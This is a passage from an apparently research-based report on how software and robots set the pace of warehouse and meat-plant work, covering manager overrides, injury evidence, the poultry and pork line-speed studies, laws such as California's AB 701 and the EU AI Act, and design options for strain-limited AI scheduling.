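Suppose 60% of recommended moves happen on ordinary shifts and 80% on the others. If the other shifts save 2 more minutes per recommendation, the extra moves saved 10 minutes each (2 ÷ 0.2), and managers had been too cautious. If they lose 4 more minutes per recommendation, the extra moves lost 20 minutes each, and managers had been right to refuse them. This tests only the moves that managers don't feel strongly about, and they may know most about the ones they would cancel on either kind of shift.

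Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used a stricter design to study pricing. In a field experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries, they blocked some of the prices that people had proposed in place of an algorithm's. To limit the business risk, they blocked only changes they expected to do worse than others, so the experiment could not measure the value of a typical override. Blocking would also be riskier in a warehouse, where a manager may be refusing to move a worker because the worker is hurt.

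A different test could show whether managers override the software to hoard workers. On randomly chosen shifts, the company could credit managers with the output of anyone they lend to another area. If overrides fall sharply on those shifts, managers had probably been protecting their own figures. If overrides don't change, managers more likely believe the software is wrong.

These trials would have to be large. Suppose output per labour hour normally varies by about 5% from shift to shift, and the software improves it by 0.3%, roughly the share of hours in the disputed projection. A standard calculation for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement gives:

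shifts in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (5 ÷ 0.3)² ≈ 4,400

One building with two shifts a day would need about 12 years to complete both groups. A hundred such buildings could do it in about six weeks, if their shifts are independent. Amazon is one of the few companies that could run such a trial.

### The same work from a machine or a person

Workers may also care who assigns their work. Bai, Dai and colleagues tested this at an Alibaba warehouse (*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, 2022). For 15 days, half of the pickers received their lists from a machine and the other half from a person. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups, so only the apparent source of the work differed.

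Pickers rated assignment by the machine 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations fairer and worked 15.56% to 17.86% more efficiently under it. The effect lasted beyond the first day, so novelty alone does not explain it, and a second field experiment with different workers gave similar results.

The first experiment was small, with 50 workers and nearly 4,500 lists of about 20 items each, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*. Both arrangements were new to the pickers, who normally took a printed list from a pile. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how they felt about a person handing them work they used to collect themselves.

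Other research is less favourable to machines. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes the findings as mixed, with productivity rising when workers value consistency and impartiality, especially if they expect a human manager to be biased. It also warns that real management by AI is hard to reproduce in laboratory experiments.

The result from Bai and colleagues suggests a possible drawback of overrides, although they did not study them. If workers trust a machine because it has no favourites, they may trust it less once a manager can change its decisions. A worker sent to the hardest station would not know whether the software or a manager chose them. Logged reasons could help here too, if workers were allowed to see them.

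### Who gets relief from an override?

A manager's override protects the output of the manager's area, but not always the people working there. The Senate HELP Committee found that Amazon's junior managers also have to audit their workers' pace. A manager has good reason to refuse to release a very fast packer, even if a different job would rest the packer's shoulder. Workers have little power to pause or appeal, so they depend on the manager to object for them.

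Hoarding workers can still make their work easier by accident. Suppose 20 people share work that needs 17, while in the next area 17 people do work that needs 20. The first group works at 85% of a full load and the second at about 118%. If the software moves three people from the first group to the second, everyone works at 100%. That could well reduce injuries, because it relieves the most overloaded people and strain may rise steeply at high loads. A manager who refuses the move protects the first group but leaves the second overloaded.

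If the company cuts the three spare people's hours instead of sending them to help, the remaining 17 in the first area each do nearly 18% more work than before, and nobody in the second area gets any relief. Amazon's documents projected the benefit of load balancing in labour hours saved, so losing this spare capacity would count as a gain.

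## Does the pattern hold in other companies and other machine-paced work?

Evidence from outside Amazon supports part of the pattern. Factories with more industrial robots usually have fewer injuries, probably because the robots take over dangerous work. Meat and poultry plants are more like robotic warehouses because machines bring the work to people. There, the strain on a worker's hands depends on how many pieces that worker handles, and that number doesn't necessarily rise when the main line speeds up.

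### Other warehouses

All the comparisons so far between robotic and traditional warehouses come from Amazon. Walmart's warehouses had less than half Amazon's injury rate in 2020, but that figure doesn't separate sites with robots from sites without them. The field experiments at Alibaba measured speed and fairness, not injuries.

None of this shows whether robots raise injury rates at other companies. The most direct test would compare robotic and traditional sites within another large operator, such as Coupang in South Korea, Ocado in Britain or JD.com in China, using the same definition of injury at every site.

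### Factories with robots

Economists have studied robots and injuries mostly in manufacturing. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared US commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. Zones where robot exposure was one standard deviation higher had about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. That standard deviation is 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, according to EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (2024).

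In an earlier version, Gihleb and colleagues traced the effect to manufacturing firms, where injuries fell by 28%, and found no effect in sectors with less exposure to robots. This makes the result more convincing, because if the areas with more robots were becoming safer for some other reason, injuries would probably have fallen in their other sectors too. But these areas also had more mental health problems and more deaths related to drugs or alcohol.

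The pattern mostly holds in studies elsewhere. In *Robot Adoption and Occupational Health* (2025), Filomena and Principe found that robots reduced fatal and non-fatal accidents in Italy between 2008 and 2018, particularly among men. They think firms moved workers to less demanding tasks. In China, *Pain or Anxiety?* (2023) links a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to robots to a small reduction, about 0.75%, in the probability of illness or injury.

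De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic studied 15 manufacturing industries in 18 European countries from 2011 to 2019, according to the think tank ITIF (2025). They summarise their findings in *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, on the website of the IFR, the robot industry's trade federation. They associate the growth in robots with a fall of about 4.3% in the death rate and 3.2% in the injury rate. The gains came in high-tech industries such as electronics and pharmaceuticals. Low-tech industries, where most injuries happen, saw no improvement. Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* suggests that robots may increase the pace of work in low-tech industries.

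The safety gain also depended on workers' influence. It was stronger in countries such as Germany and Austria, where works councils (elected bodies that represent employees) share in some company decisions. It disappeared where the councils had only a right to be consulted. But countries with strong works councils differ from others in many ways, so the councils may not explain the difference. The ranking also changes with the measure. When Social Europe groups countries by unions and worker protection instead, Germany falls into the middle group, with a weaker effect than Finland or Denmark.

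Norway is the main exception. Umblijs and Østbakken (2025), in *Sick of Robots*, matched manufacturers' robot imports with employee records and found that sick leave lengthened by about 1.7 days. Blue-collar workers with routine tasks fared especially badly. According to *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026), musculoskeletal diagnoses were concentrated among these workers, while injuries were concentrated among technical maintenance staff.

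The studies may disagree partly because they count different things. A robot that lifts an engine block can prevent a crushed foot, which would count as an accident. Someone who feeds small parts into a machine all day may see a doctor about a sore shoulder without anyone recording an accident. Similarly, Amazon's robotic sites had fewer injuries that stopped work but more sprains and strains. But the difference in counting can't easily explain the US result, because US injury logs include strains too.

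Robots can also intensify the work that remains. *Does robotization affect job quality?* (2022) reports no clear effect on the physical environment of jobs in European regions, but a worse score for work intensity.

### Taking over the lifting or taking over the walk

In car factories, robots have handled heavy components, welded, and worked around toxic substances, according to Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution*. When robots take over tasks like these, the work left for people is usually safer. But robots that bring pods to a picker mainly take over walking, which was one of the easier parts of the job for the shoulder.

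Suppose a job has two parts. The first takes a seconds per item and puts a strain of x on some part of the body. The second takes b seconds and puts a strain of y on it. Someone who does both parts has an hourly strain of:

3600 × (x + y) ÷ (a + b)

If a robot takes over the first part, and the worker fills the time saved with more of the second, the hourly strain becomes:

3600 × y ÷ b

The new figure is lower only if y ÷ b is less than x ÷ a, which means the robot has to take over the part with more strain per second.

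For example, suppose a factory worker spends 10 seconds lifting each part, which puts 10 units of strain on the back, and 20 seconds fastening it, which adds 5. If a robot does the lifting, the worker can fasten 180 parts an hour instead of 120, but the hourly strain still falls from 1,800 units to 900. In the earlier example, by contrast, robots eliminated the picker's walk, so the rate could rise from 95 picks an hour to 450, and the strain on the shoulder rose with it.

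That happens only if the picker uses the saved time to make more picks. At the old rate of 95 picks an hour, the shoulder would work no harder and the legs would get a rest. A company would be unlikely to buy robots without raising output, but it can choose any rate between 95 and 450.

### How many birds each worker handles

Machines do almost all of the evisceration (organ removal) in a modern US chicken plant, according to The National Provisioner's *USDA to alleviate line speed regulations for poultry and pork processing*. Before and after that step, people hang live birds on moving shackles, rehang them after chilling, and cut, trim and pack the meat. These workers cannot control the speed of the line or stop to rest, according to *The Impact of Physical and Ergonomic Hazards on Poultry Abattoir Processing Workers*. This is stricter machine pacing than at a pick station, where the pod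 waits for the worker's scan.

The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, limited evisceration lines to 140 chickens a minute but gave some plants waivers to run at up to 175. It paid researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, to find out how the faster lines affected workers. Three of them, Harrison, Rempel and Harris-Adamson, had also been Washington State's experts in its case against Amazon.

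For the *Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study* (2025), Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues surveyed 1,047 workers at 11 plants between November 2023 and April 2024. The plants could not run at two different speeds for the study, so the team compared plants with one another. It filmed 480 of the workers and used sensors to measure the forearm muscles of 277.

The main outcome was a risk score for the hands, wrists and elbows, not a count of injuries. The score is the peak force a worker uses divided by the most that a standard exposure limit allows at that level of hand activity. If the limit is 3.9 on a ten-point scale and the worker uses 7.8, the score is 2. A score above 1 counts as high risk. In an earlier study of 4,321 manufacturing workers, people above that threshold had twice as high a risk of carpal tunnel syndrome as those with the lowest exposure.

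At the poultry plants, 81% of the workers assessed were above it. The table compares their scores and pain by evisceration line speed and by "piece rate", which here means the number of birds or parts a worker handles per minute, not a form of pay.

| Group | Average risk score | Moderate or severe hand or arm pain in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Line at 145 birds a minute or less | 1.4 | 48% |
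| Line between 145 and 175 | 1.2 | 39% |
| Line at 175 | 1.4 | 47% |
| Low piece rate for the job | 1.1 | 41% |
| Medium piece rate | 1.2 | 43% |
| High piece rate | 1.3 | 40% |

The risk score rose with the piece rate but not with the speed of the line. The two speeds can differ because several people share the work:

pieces per worker = speed of the worker's own line ÷ number of people sharing it

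In live hanging, for example, the slower plants had an average of 6.1 people hanging birds on a line that moved at 149 shackles a minute, while the fastest plants had 7.8 people on a line that moved at 182. The formula gives about 24 birds a minute per person in the slower plants and 23 in the fastest. The rates on film were slightly higher, at 28 and 26. If the fastest plants had used only 6.1 people, each would have had to hang nearly 30 birds a minute.

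The extra staff kept the risk from rising, but the job was still dangerous. Harris-Adamson and colleagues calculated that each live hanger should handle no more than 20.2 birds a minute, or about one every three seconds. A line running at 182 birds a minute would need nine people to stay within that limit, about one more than the fastest plants had. In breast, shoulder and tender processing, the faster plants did not add enough people to bring the piece rate down to that of slower plants.

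Piece rate and the risk score are linked partly because the score depends on how often the hands exert force. A worker who handles more birds will therefore tend to score higher, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Pain is a more independent measure, and it did not rise with piece rate.

That weakens the case against a high piece rate, though the study could easily have missed an effect. Only about 142 people in each piece-rate group gave answers about pain, too few to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points. Many people who could not bear the fastest jobs had probably also left, since annual staff turnover averaged 86% in 2023 at the seven plants that reported it.

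Injury logs might not have been enough to answer the question either, because 44% of the workers who had any work-related pain had not told a supervisor or the company nurse. About half of those who had not reported it said the pain was very mild or that they could take care of it themselves.

### The same pork plant at two speeds

The team's pork study had a stronger design. In *Swine Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study*, Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues (2025) observed six plants for several days at the usual limit of 1,106 pigs an hour and several days at speeds up to 300 an hour faster. The study enrolled 574 workers, and managers could change staffing between the two speeds.

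At the faster speeds, 46% of the workers assessed were at high risk. Compared with the usual speed, risk rose clearly at one plant, fell clearly at another and showed no clear change at the other four. At one plant, 27% of workers went from low to high risk when the line sped up, and 3% went from high to low. At another with a similar top speed, 9% went from low to high and 24% from high to low. The plant where risk was lower at the faster speed also had the lowest average piece rates in most areas.

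As in the poultry study, piece rate predicted risk better than line speed did. Each extra piece a minute raised a worker's odds of being at high risk by 7%. If that relationship holds over a wider range, ten extra pieces a minute would roughly double the odds (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97).

The results for pain differed from those in the poultry study. The odds of moderate or severe hand or arm pain were 31% higher for every 100 pigs an hour added to the faster speed. But workers were reporting pain over the previous 12 months, so the result probably reflects differences between plants more than differences between a few days at each speed. With only six plants, other differences between them could explain the result, but it is still a reason not to dismiss line speed altogether.

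### New rules for faster lines

When FSIS published both studies in January 2025, it said that line speed was not the leading factor in workers' risk and extended the waivers to 15 May, according to its *Constituent Update* (2025). In February 2026, it proposed making faster lines permanent. Plants in its newer inspection systems could process up to 175 chickens a minute instead of 140 and 60 turkeys instead of 55, while pork plants would have no fixed limit, according to Safety+Health's *USDA seeking to change line-speed restrictions in some meat-processing plants*.

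FSIS had tried to remove the pork limit before, in 2019, but the meatpackers' union sued over the danger to workers and a federal court ruled largely for the union in 2021, according to FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System* (2026).

FSIS supports its poultry proposal by citing the finding that faster evisceration is not associated with a higher risk of musculoskeletal disorders. This is accurate for the plants in the study, but a plant that sped up its lines without hiring anyone could get a very different result. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* bases the maximum speed on how long an inspector needs to examine a carcass. The proposal would also end the requirement that plants submit annual statements on worker safety.

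The National Chicken Council's *Independent Study Finds No Correlation*, a press release from the industry's trade group, does mention that adding workers offset the risk. The California Department of Public Health overstates the danger when it writes that more than 80% of workers reported working in pain. That is roughly the share with a high risk score, while 59% reported any work-related pain lasting more than a day.

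### Which part of machine-paced work does the harm?

Repetition per person, combined with force, has the most support as a cause of these injuries. Counting items can understate repetition, because handling one item takes several movements. *Causes of absenteeism and implementation of Regulatory Standard No. 36*, a paper on a beef plant in Brazil, puts the usual recommendation at no more than 25 to 33 movements a minute and reports up to 120 in some meat-processing work. An Amazon picker handling 450 items an hour, or 7.5 a minute, stays within 33 movements a minute only if each item takes no more than four. Reaching, gripping, scanning and placing may already account for all four.

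A faster pace brings both more repetition and less recovery time, so the two are hard to separate. Short breaks may not make up for a fast pace. Harris-Adamson and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Januario and colleagues in which people working quickly paused every two minutes, and the pauses changed neither their muscle activity nor how hard the work felt. This is consistent with Amazon's experience, where hourly 30-second breaks did not reduce recorded MSDs.

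The evidence that narrow tasks cause harm is weaker. Norway's routine workers did worst after robots arrived, but their jobs may also have become faster. The poultry study provides little evidence either way, because nearly everyone in it had a narrow job and the team assessed each person at one main task. Narrow tasks probably harm the body mainly by repeatedly using the same muscles, so variety would help only if the other tasks used different muscles.

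Machine pacing alone does not determine the risk. Lines set the pace at all six pork plants, yet the share of workers at high risk ranged from 22% to 64% across the plants. Neither study included a comparison group of self-paced workers, so machine pacing could still add to the risk. It may do so by stopping people from protecting themselves. In a comment opposing faster poultry lines, the Johns Hopkins Center for a Livable Future (2026) cites a 2021 study in which workers knew that sharpening their knives or adjusting their posture could reduce their risk, but felt the speed of the work prevented it. Amazon workers who skip the step stool to keep their rate up have much the same problem.

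The difference between line speed and piece rate also applies to robotic warehouses. If a building has to pick 30,000 items an hour at 100 stations, each picker has to average 300. If more robots raise the building's output to 40,000, each picker has to average 400, unless the company opens about 33 more stations. By opening more stations, Amazon could add robots without making anyone work faster, which may partly explain why its injury rate fell while its robot fleet grew. But extra stations protect pickers only if the expected rate stays at 300 when the building gets busier.

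## What do laws require of a system that sets human pace?

None of the main laws on warehouse work sets a maximum number of items an hour. Instead, they regulate what workers know about their targets, whether those targets leave time for breaks, how employers deal with physical strain, what happens to scanner data, and whether a person can overrule the software. Federal regulators do cap the speed of slaughter lines, but they do so to give inspectors enough time. The largest penalties so far have been for missing notices and for keeping data too long, both of which are easier to prove than a harmful pace.

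### Telling workers their target

California's warehouse quota law, AB 701, took effect on 1 January 2022. It covers employers with at least 100 employees at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state, and agency staff can count towards those totals. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)*, the employer has to give each worker a written description of every quota, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and any discipline that could follow from missing it.

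A worker who thinks a quota interfered with breaks or safe work can also ask for the last 90 days of their own speed data. The employer must supply it within 21 days and can face a $750 penalty if it doesn't. If the employer disciplines the worker within 90 days of their first request that year, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. A stower who gets a warning for slow work could use the data to check the manager's figures.

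A missing notice is easy to prove because the employer can either produce it or not. The California Labor Commissioner's Office's *AB 701 Legislative Report* describes how the state began by writing to 1,105 warehouse employers in autumn 2022 to request copies of their quotas. Of these, 361 replied. By late December, investigators had visited 654 of those that hadn't replied and issued 550 formal requests for documents. Some of the businesses they visited had closed or were not warehouses.

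Many employers then complied. CalMatters (2024) reports that Labor Commissioner Lilia García-Brower described "overwhelming compliance", and that the state had cited only four employers besides Amazon, including the food distributor Sysco and the discount chain Dollar General. A worker centre told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that penalties under the law had reached $7.8 million since September 2023. Amazon's $5.9 million, if included, is about three-quarters of that total.

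California cited Amazon for 46,697 violations at its Moreno Valley warehouse and 12,320 at its Redlands warehouse, at $100 each, according to 404 Media. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reports that nearly 3,000 workers were affected, which works out to about 20 violations and $2,000 in fines per worker. The state probably counted the same missing notice again for each pay period.

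According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California’s Warehouse Quotas* (2024), the state cited Amazon for failing to give written notice. It did not have to prove that the pace was too fast. Fortune described the citations more broadly, as alleging that Amazon worked people so hard that it put their safety at risk. That risk may be why the state cared about the case. Amazon appealed and was waiting for a hearing in June 2024. The $5.9 million is the state's original demand, which an appeal can reduce or cancel.

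### Does a ranking count as a quota?

Amazon's defence is that it had no quotas to disclose, because it compares workers with their peers. Under AB 701, a worker has a quota if the employer requires them to work at a specified speed, or to handle a specified amount in a set time, and may penalise them for falling short.

Amazon has a reasonable argument based on the law's wording. Suppose a warehouse warns the slowest 5 of its 100 pickers each week. A picker might avoid a warning with 240 items an hour in a slow week but need 255 in a fast one. No one has specified either speed, or could have written it down at the start of the week.

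The commissioner replied that the definition still fits, because Amazon's workers must keep up a certain speed or face discipline. Amazon's account of its system supports this. At Fall River, for example, it set targets at the speed 75% of workers were already reaching. If Amazon used the same method in California, it could have put the target in writing, along with the rule about the slowest few per cent.

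If a ranking is not a quota, any employer can avoid the law by replacing its targets with rankings, which would leave workers knowing less than before. If it is a quota, Amazon may have a bigger problem than the $5.9 million fine, because AB 701 also forbids employers to discipline workers for missing an undisclosed quota. The speed-related warnings at those two warehouses would then have been unlawful too.

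Under the state's guide to the law, a quota also includes any requirement to clear all the packages from a conveyor belt at the speed the belt runs, even if no number is specified. By the same reasoning, a company that disciplines pickers for failing to keep up with their pods would have to disclose how fast the pods arrive.

### Targets that leave no time for a break

AB 701 also limits the quotas. A quota is unlawful if it prevents a worker from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet (including a reasonable time to walk there) or following safety rules. Even a quota that doesn't forbid these things outright is unlawful if a worker who uses the toilet and fetches a step stool to work safely will then miss the target.

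This implies a ceiling, though the law does not give it as a formula. Let v be the number of items an hour a worker can handle by safe methods, H the hours of work in the shift without scheduled breaks, and b the hours that toilet visits and safety tasks take out of them. Then:

highest lawful quota = v × (H − b) ÷ H

If a worker can safely handle at most 300 items an hour (v = 300) and spends half an hour of a nine-hour workday on other things, the highest safe quota is about 283 items an hour, averaged over the nine hours. A quota of 300 would require 2,700 items in eight and a half hours, or about 318 an hour, which is faster than the worker can safely go.

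An investigator can measure the walk to the toilet, but the safe speed, v, is harder to determine because it depends on the person, the products and the height of the shelf. The state's guide does not specify whether v should be the speed of an average worker or a slow one. If it is the average worker's speed, a quota could be lawful even though many slower workers would have to skip a break to meet it.

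In the law's first year, workers complained more about the quotas themselves than about missing notices. The Labor Commissioner's Office received 168 reports by 19 December 2022, and each could allege several violations.

| Alleged violation | Reports |
|---|---|
| Quota prevents workers from following safety standards | 93 |
| Quota prevents use of the toilet | 87 |
| Quota prevents meal breaks | 75 |
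| Employer gave no description of the quota | 68 |

The state received only two complaints of retaliation in the same period. That could mean that employers rarely retaliated, or that few workers had asked for their data or knew they could complain.

Legislators wanted the law to address strain as well as breaks. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill's findings included that quotas generally leave workers no time to follow safety guidelines or recover from strenuous activity. The final law addresses safety guidelines more directly than recovery. It protects whatever recovery the breaks provide, but it does not limit how many times a worker may reach for a shelf between breaks.

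Retailers objected that the law was too broad. Before the final vote, the California Globe reported that their association agreed the state should hold bad employers accountable but saw no need for "sweeping legislation" affecting every part of the supply chain. The state later contacted more than 1,000 employers and had cited only a handful by mid-2024. For an employer that already has written targets, though, the main new task is giving workers a copy.

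### Similar laws in four other states

New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed their own versions. All four laws require employers to disclose quotas, and they ban quotas that leave no time for breaks.

| State | In force from | Employees at one warehouse | Or across the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2022 | 100 | 1,000 |
| New York | June 2023 | 100 | 1,000 |
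| Minnesota | August 2023 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Washington | July 2024 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Oregon | January 2025 | 100 | 1,000 |

Minnesota's statute has an extra provision that connects quotas to injuries. The state must open an investigation if a warehouse's injury rate is at least 30% above its industry's average. Enforcement therefore depends less on workers noticing violations and risking a complaint. But the provision also gives employers a reason to keep injuries out of the log, and a large company with a high injury rate can raise the average it is compared against.

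A federal bill, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, would have applied similar rules nationally and required OSHA, the federal safety regulator, to write an ergonomics standard. Senators introduced it in May 2024, and it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Assessing the physical strain

OSHA briefly had an ergonomics standard, but Congress repealed it in 2001. The agency now relies on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of serious recognised hazards. It must prove in each case that the hazard exists and that the employer could feasibly reduce it. This kind of proof can be hard to establish, as Washington State found when its citations over Amazon's pace of work failed.

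OSHA avoided a similar test in December 2024 by settling ten cases with Amazon, one for each of ten warehouses, weeks before trials were due to start. The US Department of Labor announced a penalty of $145,000, more than 90% of what OSHA had assessed. That is $14,500 per warehouse, and less than a dollar for each of the several hundred thousand workers the agreement covers.

Amazon's corporate ergonomics team must assess risks and pilot engineering controls. Each site must have an ergonomics lead, who prepares a local assessment, updates it at least once a year and introduces feasible controls. Amazon must give workers several ways to raise ergonomic concerns, including an anonymous one. Amazon and OSHA meet twice a year to review injury trends and the progress of the pilots.

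The department's list of measures already in place at various sites does not include a lower rate or a limit on repetitions. OSHA could still raise the issue, because it kept the right to inspect and enforce if it believes further controls are feasible and likely to reduce the risk. A longer gap between pods might qualify, but Amazon would probably dispute that it is feasible. The two sides would then have the argument over evidence that they settled to avoid.

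The agreement applies only where federal OSHA has jurisdiction, so it doesn't cover California or Washington, because state agencies enforce workplace safety there. It lasts two years, until December 2026, and either side could seek to end it after the first year.

State ergonomics rules last longer and come closer to regulating pace. New York's Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act, in force since June 2025, requires large warehouse employers to have a qualified ergonomist evaluate jobs for risk factors for musculoskeletal disorders, including rapid pace and repetitive motion. These employers therefore have to consider speed before anyone has proved that it caused an injury, but the law does not specify what pace is too fast.

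California has had a rule on repetitive motion injuries since the 1990s. It applies once doctors have diagnosed such injuries, within a year, in at least two people who do identical work at the same site. The employer must then evaluate the job, correct or minimise the exposure, and consider options that include changing the pace of work and adding breaks. AB 701 bans quotas that prevent compliance with safety standards, so the two rules together could in principle make an excessive rate unlawful. The state would have to show that the rate prevented the employer from correcting the problem.

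### How long may Amazon keep the scans?

France has addressed the pace of work through privacy law. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Employee monitoring*, each worker in Amazon's large French warehouses carries a scanner that records certain tasks in real time. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, inspected two of these warehouses in 2019. In December 2023 it fined Amazon €32 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, partly because it considered three indicators based on the scans too intrusive.

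Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which accepted all three indicators in December 2025. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, reports the court's reasons.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Why the court accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | Two scans less than 1.25 seconds apart while storing items | It identifies possible errors and does not force anyone to work faster |
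| Idle time | No scan for more than ten minutes during certain tasks | It ignores shorter pauses and legally required breaks |
| Latency time | Scanner activity just before and after a scheduled break | It covers only a small part of the shift |

The first indicator may even discourage haste, since it flags people for scanning too fast. The court's view of idle time depended partly on the ten-minute threshold. Amazon's 2019 rules at Staten Island added up every gap of at least five minutes, and the court might not have accepted such a system so easily.

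The court did find against Amazon on storage. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin of European court decisions, the company broke the GDPR's data minimisation rule by keeping all these indicators for 31 days, without distinguishing between them, for various purposes. The GDPR requires the company to justify keeping the data, and Amazon could not show why it needed each indicator for that long. The court cut the fine to €15 million, which still covered some violations that Amazon had not contested, including a failure to inform temporary workers properly about its privacy policies.

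A regulator in this kind of case does not have to prove an injury, which makes it easier to win than an ergonomics case. But the result may do less to prevent injuries, because Amazon can go on measuring idle time and expecting the same speed, provided it deletes the data sooner or explains better why it needs them.

Deleting data quickly can also make it harder to challenge a decision. California gives workers a right to 90 days of their own speed data, while the French court objected to Amazon keeping its indicators for 31 days. The two positions are compatible if the employer keeps what a worker would need to contest a warning and stops managers from browsing the rest. Deleting everything after a week would satisfy the privacy concern but leave the worker with only the manager's summary.

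### Who has to be able to overrule the software?

Article 22 of the GDPR also generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Dismissal would almost certainly qualify. A company can avoid the rule by involving a manager, but only if the manager considers the case and has the power to change the outcome. A system that sends a final warning unless a manager happens to object, as Amazon's lawyer seemed to describe in 2018, would risk breaking this rule in Europe.

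The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if an employer uses it to monitor and evaluate workers, to make decisions about promotion or dismissal, or to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. The developer must design such a system so that people can understand and override its output and stop the system. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before using the system on them.

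Some software in a robotic warehouse may fall outside these categories. A program that sends pods to stations according to the day's orders controls how fast people work, but it does not allocate tasks by anyone's behaviour or traits. Amazon's load-balancing tool would be high-risk if it chose whom to move based on each worker's speed, but it might not be if it picked whoever was nearest. A simple timer that adds up the gaps between scans may not count as AI.

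Where the Act does apply, a plan like Amazon's "hard enforcement" of staffing recommendations would be difficult to reconcile with it unless someone with authority could still refuse a move. That person need not be the picker or the picker's manager. Even if nobody at the station could stop the system, a trained supervisor in an office with the power to do so would meet the Act's requirement.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. A separate ban on AI that infers workers' emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety uses, has applied since February 2025.

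Europe has stricter rules for people who get their work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to decide on dismissals and prohibits automated systems that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. The directive doesn't cover ordinary warehouse employees, although its ban on such systems would be highly relevant to a pick station. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workers.

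In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a person to review discipline and dismissals based mainly on software. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October as too broad. Retailers had made much the same objection to AB 701.

### Have the rules slowed the work or reduced injuries?

There is no good evidence yet that these laws have reduced injuries. The California Legislature's *Bill Text* required the Labor Commissioner to report by January 2023 on quotas in warehouses with above-average injury rates, which would have been a useful start. By November 2022, the commissioner had a list of warehouses with at least 1.5 times the average injury rate but no data yet on their quotas. The office planned to compare the list with the documents employers were sending in.

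Amazon's US injury rate fell in 2022, the first year of California's AB 701, but the national rate doesn't show whether the law was responsible, because most of Amazon's workers were in states without a quota law. To credit the law, a researcher would need to show that the rate fell further in California than at the same type of warehouse elsewhere.

Disclosure alone could also raise or lower the pace. A picker who has been working at 340 items an hour out of fear, and learns that discipline starts far below that, can slow down without being disciplined. A colleague who felt comfortable at 260 may find out that the target is 300 and speed up.

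The federal settlement should have produced better evidence, since it required Amazon to give OSHA regular figures on musculoskeletal disorders and updates on its pilot programs. Outsiders would learn more about what works from even a summary of those figures, broken down by type of site and the controls each site had adopted, than they have from the fines.

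## How could an AI set tempo and allocate tasks without repeating these harms?

An AI that paces people could maximise output within a fixed limit on the strain each person accumulates in a shift. The parts of such a system exist, but nobody seems to have published a test of the whole. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) reviewed 39 papers on sensing fatigue, scheduling work and using workers' feedback, and found no validated system that connects all three in a workplace. The review left out proprietary systems, so a company may have built one privately.

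The table grades the evidence for the main design choices. A choice is "tested" if someone tried it with people and reported a benefit, "indirect" if evidence about something closely related supports it, and "reasoned" if the case for it rests on argument. The grades concern machine-paced work only. Experience elsewhere, such as airlines' long use of no-blame reporting, might justify a higher grade for some choices.

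| Design choice | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate people to a job that strains different muscles | Tested | One Amazon pilot, at one site for about three months |
| Let the worker trigger the next task | Tested for workload, not injuries | Short experiments |
| Adjust the workstation to the worker's posture | Tested for posture, not injuries | One experiment |
| Limit each person's accumulated exposure | Indirect | Strain rises with the number of items each person handles |
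| Stop counting pauses against the rate | Indirect | Injuries fell in 2020 when Amazon stopped monitoring rates, though other things changed too |
| Count minor injuries as well as severe ones | Indirect | Robotic sites had fewer severe injuries but more minor ones |
| Enforce long breaks | Reasoned | Amazon never enforced them, and 30-second breaks did not reduce injuries |
| Log overrides without punishing them | Reasoned | Punishment would discourage honest records |
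| Keep safety analysts independent of output targets | Reasoned | Amazon's Project Soteria, a single case |
| Stop learning software from changing the limits | Reasoned | EU law has a similar rule for machines' safety functions |

### A limit on strain or a price for it

Let n be the number of items a worker handles at a particular job, v the value of each item, e the strain it adds, and L the most strain that worker should accumulate in a shift. The scheduling problem is then:

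maximise the sum of v × n over all workers and jobs

so that, for each worker separately, the sum of e × n ≤ L

A real system would need separate limits for the back, the shoulders and the hands. It would also need hourly limits, or it could rush someone through the whole day's allowance before lunch.

The same form suits other teams in which an AI sets people's pace. Someone who approves the work of AI agents might need a limit on decisions per hour, because the main danger is approving things without reading them. Choosing the right limit would require separate evidence.

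The alternative is to have no limit and subtract a cost for injuries, where c is the price of one unit of strain:

maximise the sum of (v − c × e) × n

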